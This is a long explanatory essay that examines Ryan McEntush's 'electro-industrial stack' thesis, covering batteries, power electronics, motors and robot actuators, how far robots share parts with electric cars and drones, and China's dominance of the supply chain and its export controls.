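# Ryan McEntush on the hardware behind robots and physical AI

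## Who Ryan McEntush is and what the electro-industrial stack contains

The electro-industrial stack is the set of technologies that lets software move physical machines: processed minerals and metals, batteries, power electronics, motors and actuators, and computing. Electric cars, drones, industrial robots and grid batteries all use it. Ryan McEntush, an investing partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), named it in *The Electro-Industrial Stack Will Move the World* (2025). "Stack" is a software term for layers built on top of one another. McEntush argues that the countries that master these layers will set the direction of industry and weapons, and that the United States is losing the capacity to build them. Much of the discussion now uses the term "physical AI", meaning AI that senses and acts through a machine such as a robot, drone or vehicle.

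McEntush is an investor on a16z's American Dynamism team, which backs companies in fields such as energy, mining, manufacturing and defense. His profile page, a16z's *Ryan McEntush*, lists an economics degree from the University of California, Santa Barbara, work in sales and operations at the cybersecurity company Teleport, and a blog, Ryanomics, that covers topics from Arctic trade routes to lunar colonization. The team's investments include KoBold Metals, which explores for minerals, and Base Power, which sells battery storage. He also co-wrote the announcements *Investing in Mariana Minerals* (2025), *Investing in Heron Power* (2026), on a power-electronics company, and *Investing in Chariot Defense* (2026), on battlefield power. His firm therefore stands to gain if readers take his advice.

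His writing on the stack starts with raw materials in *It's Time to Mine* (2025), which he and his colleague Erin Price-Wright published on May 29. The essay that names the stack followed on August 25. a16z ran a short version in its newsletter late that year, and a podcast, *Big Ideas 2026* (2025), covered the theme on December 25. The second main text, *Everything is Computer* (2026), appeared on January 7. It adds sensors to the list and discusses what he calls the modular middle, the firms that make tested subsystems out of cheap standard parts. In mid-2026 he and John Aguillard wrote *Keeping the Drone Swarm Alive* for a16z, about the fuel, spare parts and ports that unmanned fleets need. a16z lists two newer items under his name, one on data centers in Texas and one, with several startup founders, on critical infrastructure.

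### One robot joint, from ore to motion

A robot's elbow is a convenient place to see the layers at work. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the elbow must deliver 40 newton-meters of torque, about what it takes to hold a 10-kilogram weight at the end of a 40-centimeter forearm, while it turns at 3 radians per second, or roughly half a revolution. Mechanical power is torque times angular speed:

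40 N·m × 3 rad/s = 120 W

A 48-volt battery would supply 120 watts at 120 ÷ 48 = 2.5 amps, before losses. If the electronics, motor and gears together wasted a quarter of the power they received, the battery would have to deliver 160 watts, or 3.3 amps.

**Materials.** The elbow and its battery need lithium and graphite for the cells, copper for the motor windings, neodymium for the magnets and possibly gallium for the switches. McEntush and Price-Wright divide the route from rock to part into exploration, extraction, processing and manufacturing, and they put the bottleneck at processing. To get battery-grade lithium hydroxide from the mineral spodumene, a plant has to roast it, leach it, purify the result and crystallize it. Rare earths are harder to separate because they resemble one another chemically, and a refinery may need hundreds of rounds of solvent extraction. China leads in this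 refining stage, which is called the midstream. The last step, turning pure metals into magnets and battery materials, takes little floor space but a great deal of know-how. A small deviation in particle size or crystal structure there can weaken the magnet or shorten the battery's life.

**Battery.** McEntush notes that before lithium-ion cells, people mostly consumed electricity as they generated it. A machine that runs unplugged needs a battery with enough energy density, which is how much energy fits in a given weight or volume, and enough power density, which is how fast that energy can come out. If a robot averages 500 watts, including all its joints and computers, a 1-kilowatt-hour battery runs it for two hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, that battery weighs 5 kilograms, and doubling the runtime to four hours adds another 5 kilograms for the joints to carry.

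**Power electronics.** The battery supplies steady direct current, but the motor needs currents that rise and fall in three sets of coils in time with the rotor. A circuit called an inverter produces these currents using transistors that switch fully on and off, often tens of thousands of times a second. The longer each transistor stays on within a cycle, the higher the average voltage the coil receives. A control chip adjusts these intervals to set the motor's torque.

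Most such switches have been made of silicon. McEntush emphasizes two newer materials, silicon carbide and gallium nitride, which he says switch faster, tolerate more heat and allow more precise digital control. Both are called wide-bandgap semiconductors because their electrons need about three times as much energy as silicon's to break loose and conduct. They also withstand an electric field roughly ten times as strong before they fail, so a switch for a given voltage can be much thinner, which lowers its resistance. The switch also changes state faster. Each change wastes energy as heat because the device briefly carries current while there is still voltage across it, so a faster change wastes less. Designers can use the gain to improve efficiency or to raise the switching rate, which permits smaller coils and capacitors elsewhere in the circuit.

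How much this matters depends on the machine. McEntush places silicon carbide in car inverters, fast chargers and large solar and wind plants, and gallium nitride in compact chargers, telecom equipment and radar. At 48 volts, good silicon transistors work well in the elbow. Gallium nitride could make its drive circuit smaller, while silicon carbide is worth its price at hundreds of volts.

**Motor and gearing.** In a permanent-magnet motor, current in the fixed coils pushes against the field of magnets on the rotor. Torque equals the current times a constant that grows with the strength of the magnets' field. Neodymium-iron-boron magnets, the usual rare-earth type, have roughly three times the flux density of cheap ferrite ones. Ideally, doubling the field halves the current needed for a given torque and cuts heat in the copper to a quarter, because that heat rises with the square of the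 current. In practice, the motor's steel saturates, which reduces these gains somewhat. Heat is usually what limits a joint. An elbow holding a weight still does no mechanical work, so the 120-watt calculation above would give zero, but its motor keeps drawing current and warming up.

McEntush also describes alternatives to permanent-magnet motors. Induction motors are rugged and need no rare earths, but they are less efficient. Wound-field motors replace the magnets with powered coils, which add complexity and heat. Switched-reluctance motors have no magnets and tolerate high temperatures, but they need sophisticated control. Tesla moved from induction to permanent-magnet motors for efficiency and later signaled a design without rare earths, while BMW and Renault have used wound-field motors in their cars.

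Few small motors produce 40 newton-meters directly. A reducer, a precision gearbox, trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 50 to 1 and no friction, the motor in the example needs to produce only 0.8 newton-meters, at 150 radians per second, or about 1,400 revolutions per minute. The power is still 120 watts. The reducer also adds friction and a little play between the gear teeth, and it makes the joint yield less readily when something pushes on it. An actuator combines the motor, reducer, sensors and drive circuit in one housing. Electric actuators are also replacing hydraulic ones in aircraft flight surfaces, landing gear and missile fins, where McEntush says they are lighter and more reliable and allow finer control.

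**Sensors and computing.** An encoder on the shaft measures the elbow's angle, and another sensor measures the current. A microcontroller, which is a small, simple processor, compares both readings with their targets and corrects the inverter's timing, typically thousands of times a second. A much larger and more complex processor elsewhere in the robot interprets camera images and decides where the arm should go. McEntush's August essay is almost entirely about the larger kind, specifically graphics processors that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes with its most advanced processes. Any account of what a country must be able to make should distinguish between the two kinds of processor.

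### "Behave like software"

McEntush defines the stack as "the technologies that enable machines to behave like software". He means that engineers can test an electrified machine in simulation before they build it, change its behavior afterward by sending it new code over a network, and use the data it sends back to improve the next version. While the machine runs, perception, planning and control form a closed loop in which it measures the result of each action and corrects the next one. He expects language models, layered on top of this, to turn a spoken or written intention into code, and the code into motion.

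He contrasts this with manufacturing productivity in the United States, which rose in the 1990s with information technology and automation, then flattened in the mid-2000s. He says firms had taken the easy gains, and further automation ran into institutional and physical obstacles. Software could plan production and design parts, but a person usually had to carry out the last step. Industrial machines had digital interfaces, but using them required custom code and operators with years of unwritten knowledge about how to get a particular machine to work. Factories run on programmable logic controllers, rugged computers that read switches and sensors and control machinery by preset rules. McEntush complains that these controllers turned out to be "hardly programmable".

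In *America must embrace the Electric Age, or fall behind*, published on his blog Noahpinion in early 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that electric machines should do better because pushing electrons through a wire gives much finer control over where energy goes than "blowing up hot gases to turn some gears". Electricity long lacked combustion's brute strength, which Smith says the lithium-ion battery, the rare-earth motor and power electronics supplied. In January 2026 McEntush put the same idea more grandly, calling electric systems "the native substrate for code".

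Much of this is settled engineering. Closed-loop control of electric motors is decades old, carmakers already update vehicles on the road, and simulation is routine, though it never quite reproduces real friction and contact. But the age of these methods is also a problem for McEntush's argument. Factory robots had electric motors, inverters and encoders while productivity stood still, and he counts industrial robots among the machines that already run on the stack, so electrification can't be what they lacked. His argument therefore depends mainly on the AI, because by his own description what was missing was a cheap way to tell a machine what to do and have it cope with conditions nobody had programmed for.

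He forecasts that autonomous systems and agents will take control of physical workflows during the 2020s, and that an interface "as natural as a conversation" will replace years of technical training. Language models already write code routinely, so the first step in his argument holds. He offers little evidence for the rest. He cites a company called Diode, which uses language models to help design circuit boards, and unnamed others that have reasoning models supervise autonomous systems. Design and supervision are useful, but neither is the same as moving an arm safely among people. A language model also doesn't need to run the fast control loop at the elbow. It can write or select the program while conventional control code keeps correcting the current.

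McEntush himself identified a further limit. Machines need fuel, spare parts and people to recover them, whereas software can be copied at almost no cost and does not wear out. In their mid-2026 text on drones, he and Aguillard write that a single MQ-9, a large American military drone, took more than 180 people to keep running, and they warn that removing people from the vehicle "only moves the bottleneck". They also cite the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, on the Navy's attempts to shrink ships' crews through automation. The automated systems did not work as intended, maintenance costs rose, and the Navy ended up adding crew.

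### Who else was writing about it

The phrase is McEntush's, but others were already discussing the idea. Smith says he argued in 2024 that the world was shifting from combustion to electricity. In May 2025, Daan Walter, Sam Butler-Sloss and Kingsmill Bond, analysts at the energy think tank Ember, published a post on why Western countries had been slow to embrace the technology. On August 14, eleven days before McEntush's essay, Smith and Sam D'Amico, founder of the appliance company Impulse Labs, discussed the "Electric Tech Stack" on Metacast's podcast *Why Electricity Is Eating the World* (2025).

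The longest treatment is *The Electric Slide* (McCormick and D'Amico, 2025), in which Packy McCormick, who writes the newsletter Not Boring, mentions that McEntush had published "just yesterday". It covers four technologies in 40,000 words: lithium-ion batteries, magnets and motors, power electronics, and embedded compute, meaning the microcontrollers inside machines. Its distinctive contribution is a set of cost curves, which McEntush's piece lacks. McCormick and D'Amico find that battery packs have become 98.7 percent cheaper since 1991 and that electric actuation has fallen from $204 to $5 per kilowatt since the late 1980s. (They call the latter a 98.8 percent fall, but the two prices give 97.5.) Weighting the four technologies equally, they put the cost decline since 1990 at 99 percent, or 12.6 percent a year. These declines explain much of why the same old components are suddenly appearing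 in so many new products.

Smith's *Why every country needs to master the Electric Tech Stack* (2025) followed on September 23. His stack contains only batteries, electric motors and power electronics. He mentions chips alongside it, as something governments already knew to worry about. He credits McEntush with a point he had missed, that electric machines connect to software more easily than combustion engines do. *The Electrotech Revolution*, published by Ember the same month (Walter, Butler-Sloss and Bond, 2025), uses the similar term "electrotech" for a wider group of technologies that includes solar and wind power, electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Its subject is how the world makes and uses energy. McEntush includes mines and the most advanced chips but says little about generating electricity, which he acknowledges is outside his focus.

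By the autumn, commentators were treating these texts as a group, and Latitude Media, an energy news company, listed all four as reading for a podcast on the "electric stack". The texts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the writers cite one another and some invest together. Smith discloses a stake in D'Amico's company, and McCormick reports in Not Boring's *America Spins on Westmag* that he and D'Amico invested in Westmag, an American motor maker, alongside a16z.

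## How far robots, drones and electric cars share the same parts

In *Everything is Computer*, McEntush argues that most modern machines are variations on the smartphone. The iPhone, he writes, was the first mass-market product to pack computing, power, sensing, connectivity and software into one tightly engineered device. Laptops, doorbells, drones and industrial robots have since followed the same approach. He describes an electric vehicle as "a smartphone with wheels", a drone as one with propellers, and a robot as one that moves. If he is right, a country that makes phones well already has most of what it needs to make these other machines.

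The comparison combines three claims: that these machines use the same materials and basic components, that they use the same modules, and that a firm that has learned to manufacture one can manufacture the others. McEntush is most direct about basic components. He says the same polymers, diodes and battery cells go into an industrial robot and a laptop, and he explains why Asian electronics firms make such varied products with the line "The products change; the components do not." He is more careful about modules than his slogans suggest, because he also says that electronics firms designed their modules to order, using shared inputs. He makes the claim about manufacturing skill when he explains how a phone company can build cars. Such a company already understands batteries, sensors, computing, cooling, wireless and high-volume production, and in his view it doesn't need much more.

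### The modular middle

In McEntush's examples, firms in the modular middle turn cheap standard parts into working components. Silicon carbide switches are cheap, but it is hard to build them into an inverter that stays within its temperature limits as a car accelerates and brakes. A drone motor uses ordinary magnets and windings, but the maker has to seal it and make it withstand vibration. Battery makers buy commodity chemicals, and the hard part is getting a high yield of good cells and fitting them into a compact, reliable pack.

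These examples suggest that the machines can share what goes into a module more than the module itself. A 120-kilowatt car inverter handles a thousand times the power of the 120-watt robot elbow described earlier, so it won't be used in a robot arm. The supply of transistors and the experience of cooling and testing them can still carry over. Robots can likewise use cells from the big car-battery makers. But robot batteries come in all sizes with no standard, and a four-legged robot and a humanoid need different ones, according to *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, a March 2025 study by the technology research firm SemiAnalysis.

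McEntush contrasts electronics with the traditional car industry. Henry Ford's Rouge plant took in raw materials and turned out finished cars. As cars grew more complex, carmakers handed whole subsystems to suppliers such as ZF, Bosch and Aisin, which sold them to several brands. Mazda and Lotus, for instance, use Toyota drivetrains. That spread the cost of a design, but only across cars. Phone parts have spread beyond phones to other kinds of machines. Lithium-ion cells made electric cars viable, phone cameras let autonomous machines see, and the accelerometers that rotate a phone's screen now steady drones.

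The contrast is slightly oversimplified. Carmakers were buying tiny accelerometers for airbags in the 1990s, before phones had them, so that part moved from cars to phones. Bosch, one of McEntush's examples of a supplier confined to cars, is now partnering with the German robot maker Neura Robotics to supply components and produce motors, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*.

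### Firms that moved from one machine to another

McEntush's main example is Xiaomi, the phone company whose $40,000 electric sedan he compares to a Porsche for performance and polish. The car shows that a phone maker can learn to build cars quickly. It is weaker evidence that phones and cars share parts, because Xiaomi bought the batteries for its first model from BYD and CATL, which already made car batteries. Xiaomi also had the advantage of starting in China, which assembled 31.3 million vehicles in 2024, about 41 percent of them battery-electric or plug-in hybrid, according to *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026).

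BYD took longer. It began making battery cells in 1994 and launched its first battery-only car, the e6, in October 2011, a year when buyers across China bought 8,159 electric vehicles. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe how it then brought motors, power modules, transmissions and car bodies in-house, eventually making about 75 percent of its Seal sedan itself. Battery expertise got BYD into the business, but it had to learn or develop much of the rest. McEntush adds that the company also builds buses, ships and trains. The claim that BYD manufactures drones for DJI is unconfirmed. It does not appear in his January essay, and Knuhtsen and colleagues describe DJI bringing flight controllers, camera stabilizers and motors in-house.

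Some electronics companies have failed to move into drones or cars. GoPro, an American maker of action cameras, launched its Karma drone in 2016, then had to recall it because some units lost power during operation. SemiAnalysis blames GoPro's distance from its suppliers. The company designed in California and waited weeks for each new version from factories in Asia, while DJI could get almost any part in Shenzhen within hours. Apple, whose production engineering McEntush holds up as a model, gave up on its car in 2024 after about a decade of work. Skill at making electronics evidently helps most when suppliers are close by.

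Tesla's move from cars to humanoid robots shows that only some parts carry over. McKinsey reports that Tesla adapted its self-driving computer for its robot, Optimus, and uses that single computer for perception, motion control and safety. For the joints, Tesla designed its own motors and gearboxes. Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its latest hands, and these have no close equivalent in a car.

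### What a humanoid shares with a car

Those joints account for much of a humanoid's cost. Reyk Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that actuators make up 50 to 70 percent of its bill of materials, the total cost of its parts. Knuhtsen said in ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here*, a June 2026 interview, that they based the range on cost estimates for several humanoids but have published only one, for the G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree. McKinsey's range is 40 to 60 percent. The parts most like those in a phone are a small share of the cost, with batteries at 5 to 10 percent and computing at 10 to 15 percent.

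An actuator is itself a mixture. McKinsey sorts humanoid parts by how ready their suppliers are for mass production, and Cheung (2025), in *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware*, goes through who makes them. Put together, their accounts look roughly like this:

| Part | Made at scale for cars or drones? | What limits reuse in a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | Yes | China does about 90 percent of processing |
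| Brushless motors and windings | Yes | Joints need other shapes and more torque for their weight |
| Drive circuits | Yes | They must fit inside the joint and pass safety certification |
| Joint-angle sensors | Partly | Many versions are too slow or drift too much for balancing |
| Strain-wave reducers | No | Few makers, very fine tolerances |
| Planetary roller screws | No | Narrow supplier base, long waits |
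| Force and touch sensors | Hardly | Slow calibration, no standard design |

Some designers use roller screws in robot legs to turn a motor's rotation into a strong straight push. Cheung writes that four out of five roller screws bought in China in 2023 were imported. Robot fingers use coreless motors, which have no iron in the rotor and run with very little vibration. Maxon of Switzerland, Faulhaber of Germany and Portescap of the United States together had more than 70 percent of that market.

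Sensors outside the joints are easier to buy. Shin Yeong-bin of the Korean news outlet Edaily (Shin, 2026) reported that the cameras, laser scanner and main control chip in a disassembled Unitree G1 were off-the-shelf parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues, however, say Unitree develops its own laser scanners and depth cameras. The two accounts may describe different versions of the robot, but either way Unitree could draw on an existing market.

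### Two ways to build a joint

How much of its actuator a robot can share with drones and electric cars depends on the gearing. The conventional choice is a small motor with a strain-wave reducer, often called a harmonic drive after the Japanese company that makes the best-known ones. An oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup and presses the teeth on the outside of the cup into a rigid ring at two opposite points. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the plug shifts the cup against the ring by the difference. With 102 teeth on the ring and 100 on the cup, the motor has to turn 100 ÷ 2 = 50 times for the joint to turn once. The gear is compact and has almost no play, but it is hard to manufacture because the cup must bend on every rotation without cracking. Knuhtsen and colleagues count about 13 manufacturing steps, including hours of heat treatment and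 cutting to tolerances of microns.

Unitree chose the quasi-direct-drive actuator, which pairs a large motor with a simple planetary gearbox at a ratio below about 20 to 1. In a planetary gearbox, a central gear turns several others that roll around inside a toothed ring, and many factories can cut these gears on standard machines. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it is 95 to 98 percent efficient, compared with 85 to 90 percent for strain-wave gears, and costs up to 80 percent less. The actuator also yields when something pushes on the arm, and because friction is low, the controller can estimate the force on the joint from the motor current. This can reduce the need for force sensors, which are hard to source.

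A lower gear ratio makes the motor run hotter. At 50 to 1, the elbow from the earlier example needed 0.8 newton-meters from its motor. At 10 to 1 it needs 4. The same motor would have to draw five times the current and would produce 25 times the heat in its windings, so the designer has to fit a bigger motor with more copper and magnet. Early G1 robots could hold 2 kilograms at arm's length for only a few seconds before they had to cool down. Knuhtsen and colleagues say newer ones manage 5 kilograms for about a minute, though they had no endurance-test data. They also say the G1 can carry light loads for 10 to 15 minutes and then rests for 5 to 10. In the ChinaTalk interview later that month, Knuhtsen instead said it works for 5 to 10 minutes and then rests for 10 to 15.

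So the smartphone comparison fits Unitree's design better than it fits a robot with harmonic drives. Unitree shifted cost and difficulty from a specialist gearbox to the motor. This let it use what Knuhtsen and colleagues describe as more than 3,000 drone-component suppliers, many of which had already scaled up production of motors, drives and batteries. The shift also made the robot more dependent on magnets.

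### How much money sharing saves

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a robot's parts cost $30,000, of which actuators are $18,000. Half of the actuator cost, $9,000, goes on parts that cars and drones also use, and larger production cuts the price of that half by 40 percent:

$9,000 × 0.40 = $3,600 saved, and $3,600 ÷ $30,000 = 12%

The robot's parts now cost $26,400. The saving is useful, but the total is still above the widely cited long-term target, which McKinsey gives as under $20,000. Current costs run from about $30,000 to $150,000. Even if the shared half of the actuators were free, the parts would cost $21,000. With a quasi-direct-drive design in which 80 percent of the actuator cost was shared, the same 40 percent cut would save about 19 percent of the robot's total parts cost.

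Car production has already made the shared parts cheap, so a few thousand extra robots will hardly change their price. The prices of specialist parts may have further to fall once somebody orders them in quantity. Robot hands have already become cheaper with little help from car production. Chloe Liao (2026), in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*, attributes the fall in price to competition among Chinese robot suppliers, although precision parts resisted it.

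Industry analysts often reduce the overlap to a percentage. Vanessa Liao (2026), in *China's automakers pursue three humanoid robot strategies*, puts the overlap between electric-car and humanoid supply chains at 60 percent. Gasgoo (2026) reports that Wang Xianbin, a vice president at the Gasgoo Research Institute, put it at 60 to 70 percent at a seminar. Wang did not explain how he reached his figure. The percentage could vary widely depending on whether it counts suppliers, types of part or total cost, and only a share of total cost would help much in estimating the price of a robot. It is also unclear whether the 60 percent includes motors that a car supplier would have to redesign for a robot's knee.

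Sharing suppliers also has a drawback. VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a policy primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that robot makers order so little that nearly all their suppliers depend on other industries, such as cars and aerospace. Robot makers have to wait when those customers want more. Robots also have no standard bill of materials, so each company asks for something slightly different. McKinsey calls this a "premodular phase" and says robot companies build their own actuators because they can't buy suitable ones. McEntush makes a similar complaint about America's missing middle, but McKinsey is describing the humanoid industry as a whole. Car suppliers are now trying to fill the gap, and one large supplier, which McKinsey does not name, signed three humanoid actuator partnerships in five months.

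### The factory-robot exception

China leads the world in batteries and electric cars but, by most accounts, not in factory robots, which suggests that mastery of one electric machine doesn't carry over easily to the others. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, puts the Japanese and European share of traditional industrial robots at about 85 percent. It also finds that China does not control most of the major components, which buyers can usually get from the United States, Japan, Europe or other allied suppliers.

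The hardware helps explain why. In VerWey's comparison of robot types, a factory arm typically has no battery, since it draws power from the wall, and it has little sensing beyond its own joints. McEntush's line about the battery cells that power an industrial robot therefore doesn't fit the typical factory arm. The arm needs six or seven very precise motors, and gearboxes that stay accurate under heavy loads. Phone factories give little practice in making such gearboxes, which SemiAnalysis found were the largest single cost, at 14 percent. It also found that one Japanese company, Nabtesco, supplied nearly 60 percent of the gearboxes for medium and large robots.

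FAI's 85 percent share for Japan and Europe does not fit with other figures for Chinese firms. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Chinese firms were approaching half of their home market, and China buys roughly half of the world's new industrial robots. That would give Chinese firms nearly a quarter of units worldwide. FAI may be measuring revenue, where cheap robots count for less, or treating KUKA as European although a Chinese company owns it. Either way, FAI says China's share has grown significantly over the past decade.

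Whether AI-driven robots will follow the same pattern depends partly on how much precision they need. A conventional arm repeats a programmed path without visual feedback, so any error in its gears affects the weld. A robot that tracks its hand with cameras can correct some of that error as it moves, so it can use cheaper mechanical parts. FAI uses collaborative robots, which are lighter arms that work near people and rely more on software, as a proxy for AI-driven factory robots. It finds China more competitive in collaborative robots than in traditional ones.

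Collaborative arms commonly use strain-wave gears, so China's progress with these arms also suggests that its manufacturers can learn to make the hardest part of the joint. Sources disagree on how far China has got with the gears. SemiAnalysis puts the home market share of Leaderdrive, the main Chinese maker, at 90 percent, while Cheung puts it at 26 percent in 2023. Cheung also describes a dependence on imported equipment. Factories in China make more than 80 percent of the rotary vector reducers used in heavy joints, according to the chief scientist of one Chinese producer, but they import about 90 percent of their equipment, mostly from Japan.

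## Whether countries that cannot build the hardware fall behind

McEntush wrote in a16z's newsletter in late 2025 that the nations that master the electro-industrial stack "will define the future of industrial ...". This could mean that a country that can't produce the hardware can't deploy it either. He leaned toward this strong reading in his August essay, warning that without a good supplier base at home, the defense company Anduril "can't field drones" and Base Power can't deliver battery storage. On a weaker reading, the country still gets its robots and drones, but it pays more, improves them more slowly and risks a foreign government cutting off the parts.

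Both readings require the same four premises: China makes most of the hardware, making it lowers costs and speeds up improvement, China can withhold it, and better AI can't make up for not having it. Which reading is right depends on how well each premise holds.

### How much of it China makes

In August 2025 McEntush thought China was ahead in most layers of the stack, but not all. Chinese firms controlled mineral refining. CATL supplied about 40 percent of the world's electric-car battery capacity and BYD about 20 percent, and Tesla bought cells and manufacturing equipment from them. Western firms led in the highest-performing servos (motors that hold a precise position), but small-drone motors came overwhelmingly from China.

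McEntush thought the United States had a technical edge in wide-bandgap power chips, though China dominated gallium and was building quickly. A $2.8 billion silicon carbide plant in Wuhan had reportedly ramped up in about 18 months, while Wolfspeed, the American pioneer of the material, was in bankruptcy. (It emerged that September with much less debt.) In computing, Chinese firms led in older chips and cheap packaging. The West led in chip-design software, in lithography, which prints the circuits, and in the programming tools for the chips, but it had little leading-edge manufacturing outside Taiwan.

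Humanoid robots have since become the product China dominates most. Chinese makers shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to a widely repeated figure from the research firm Smart Analytics Global (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026). Forbes contributor John Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, uses a slightly lower share from the market researcher IDC. Counterpoint Research (2026) made its own count of shipments, and Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a much higher count from a Chinese industry committee.

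| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Chinese makers' share | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 95% | 69% research, education, performance and government data collection |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Top five makers, all Chinese, had 86% | Over 60% entertainment, research and data production |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | Over 97% | Over 70% "industrial and commercial" |
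| Chinese industry committee | Over 40,000 from China alone | 97% | Not broken down |

The committee probably defines a humanoid more broadly, and it released its number at a trade conference. The disagreement about uses matters more. Counterpoint puts manufacturing at only 13 percent of shipments and logistics at 5, so Smart Analytics Global may count a robot rented out to dance at a shopping mall as commercial. Many of the rest produce training data. Koetsier writes that some went to "government data centers", but *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives IDC's category as data-collection centers. The whole market was worth about $740 million in those six months. China therefore dominates humanoids while their uses are "still so limited", as the investor Chibo Tang told Fortune (2026).

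Factory robots are a larger and more established business. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026. China installed 354,000, or 59 percent. The United States was second with almost 38,500, followed by Japan (36,219), South Korea (30,000) and Germany (just under 25,000).

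Those figures are for installations, and production is less concentrated. Chinese makers sold 195,000 robots at home, about a third of all installations worldwide. Their share of the home market slipped from 57 to 55 percent because foreign makers' sales in China grew even faster. China accounted for only 16.7 percent of world robot exports in 2024, up from 5.9 percent in 2020, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

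China also depends on other countries for components, software and machine tools, which its robotics industry still imports, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. No country masters every layer. China dominates particular steps, such as refining rare earths and making battery cells, drone motors and now humanoids. Other countries are exposed at each step only to the extent that they can't buy the same product elsewhere.

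### What makers gain in cost and speed

It is plausible that a robot's parts cost two to three times as much without China, but the evidence is thin. The most quoted estimate is for Tesla's Optimus. RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) reports, from an estimate cited by McKinsey, that the second-generation robot's parts cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them, or 2.85 times as much. Trader Joe (2026), in the investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2*, credits nearly identical numbers to Morgan Stanley research from 2025. These are almost certainly the same estimate, so McKinsey's use of it adds no independent support. The estimate is also for a prototype that Tesla showed in 2023, when few suppliers outside China had any large orders for humanoid parts. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite a separate estimate by SemiAnalysis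 that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

Whether such a penalty keeps robots out of American workplaces depends on how many hours they work. Take the extra $85,000 at face value and spread it over three years:

- One full shift, 2,000 hours a year: $85,000 ÷ 6,000 = about $14 an hour
- Around the clock, 6,000 hours a year: $85,000 ÷ 18,000 = about $4.70 an hour
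- One shift, but resting two-thirds of the time: $85,000 ÷ 2,000 = $42.50 an hour

American factory workers earn roughly $30 an hour. A robot that could do a worker's job day and night might be worth buying even at the higher price, but one that keeps overheating would not be. Going by the work and rest times that Knuhtsen gave ChinaTalk in June 2026 for Unitree's G1, the robot that keeps overheating is closer to reality for now.

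The G1 is also the best evidence that manufacturers improve their machines quickly. Knuhtsen said that a year or two earlier it worked for five minutes at most and then sat idle for 30 minutes to an hour. The share of time it spends working has since risen from roughly a tenth to a third or more. Niko Ciminelli, a venture investor who advises SemiAnalysis, credits this to Unitree building its own actuators with suppliers nearby. Workers still assemble most Chinese robots by hand and the designs keep changing, so a company that hands production to a contractor too early stops seeing what goes wrong. SemiAnalysis argues more generally that a maker gets to a reliable, affordable robot by building it repeatedly and fixing each small mistake.

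Volume helps the suppliers too. According to SemiAnalysis, as BYD's orders for battery cells and cars increased, companies such as Hunan Yuneng in cathode materials and Inovance in motors and inverters grew up to serve it and sold it better parts for less. Unitree already has room to cut prices. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley put Unitree's average price at about $25,000 and its gross margin at roughly 60 percent, which implies a production cost near $10,000. At a 20 percent margin, Unitree could charge $12,500, and Ciminelli expects Chinese firms to accept lower margins than American firms would.

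Some American companies are trying to get the same advantages at home. Humanoid Guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence* reports that the robot maker 1X designs and manufactures motors and other critical parts in Hayward, California, and that Figure AI is also bringing more work in-house. These efforts are a serious objection to the claim that only China can support fast improvement, but they do less to address cost. Ciminelli says that many American firms wind their own motors but buy the magnets and even the aluminum from outside. Knuhtsen adds that most venture capitalists won't consider investing in a machine shop, because it can't offer the returns of a software company. Taking apart a G1 to copy it wouldn't solve this either, because, as Knuhtsen points out, someone would still have to build the copy.

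### When China withholds supplies

In October 2024, China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio assembled its drones in California and had moved most of its parts supply out of China, but it still bought batteries there, and the sanctions cut them off. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, told customers that the company would ration batteries to one per drone and did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. Skydio stayed in business and kept shipping, which fits the weak reading, but losing the supply of one part disrupted the whole product for months.

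On April 4, 2025, after new American tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets containing them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help the neodymium magnets in robots' joint motors keep their strength when the motors get hot. Elon Musk told investors that month that the rules were affecting Tesla's Optimus robot, and that China wanted assurances Tesla would not use the magnets for military purposes. Luna Sun of the South China Morning Post quoted Xu Xuecheng, a Chinese researcher of humanoid robots, who expected Tesla to put mass production of Optimus on hold. The rules also hurt carmakers. Ford shut its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May because it lacked magnets.

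China announced a much broader set of rules in October 2025, which would have required licenses even for some goods that foreign factories made with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi reached a truce, China suspended those rules until November 10, 2026, and a separate ban on gallium exports to the United States until November 27. Unless China renewed the suspensions, the rules and the ban now apply. The April 2025 license requirement was not suspended and has no end date, although China has begun granting some exporters general licenses that cover repeated shipments.

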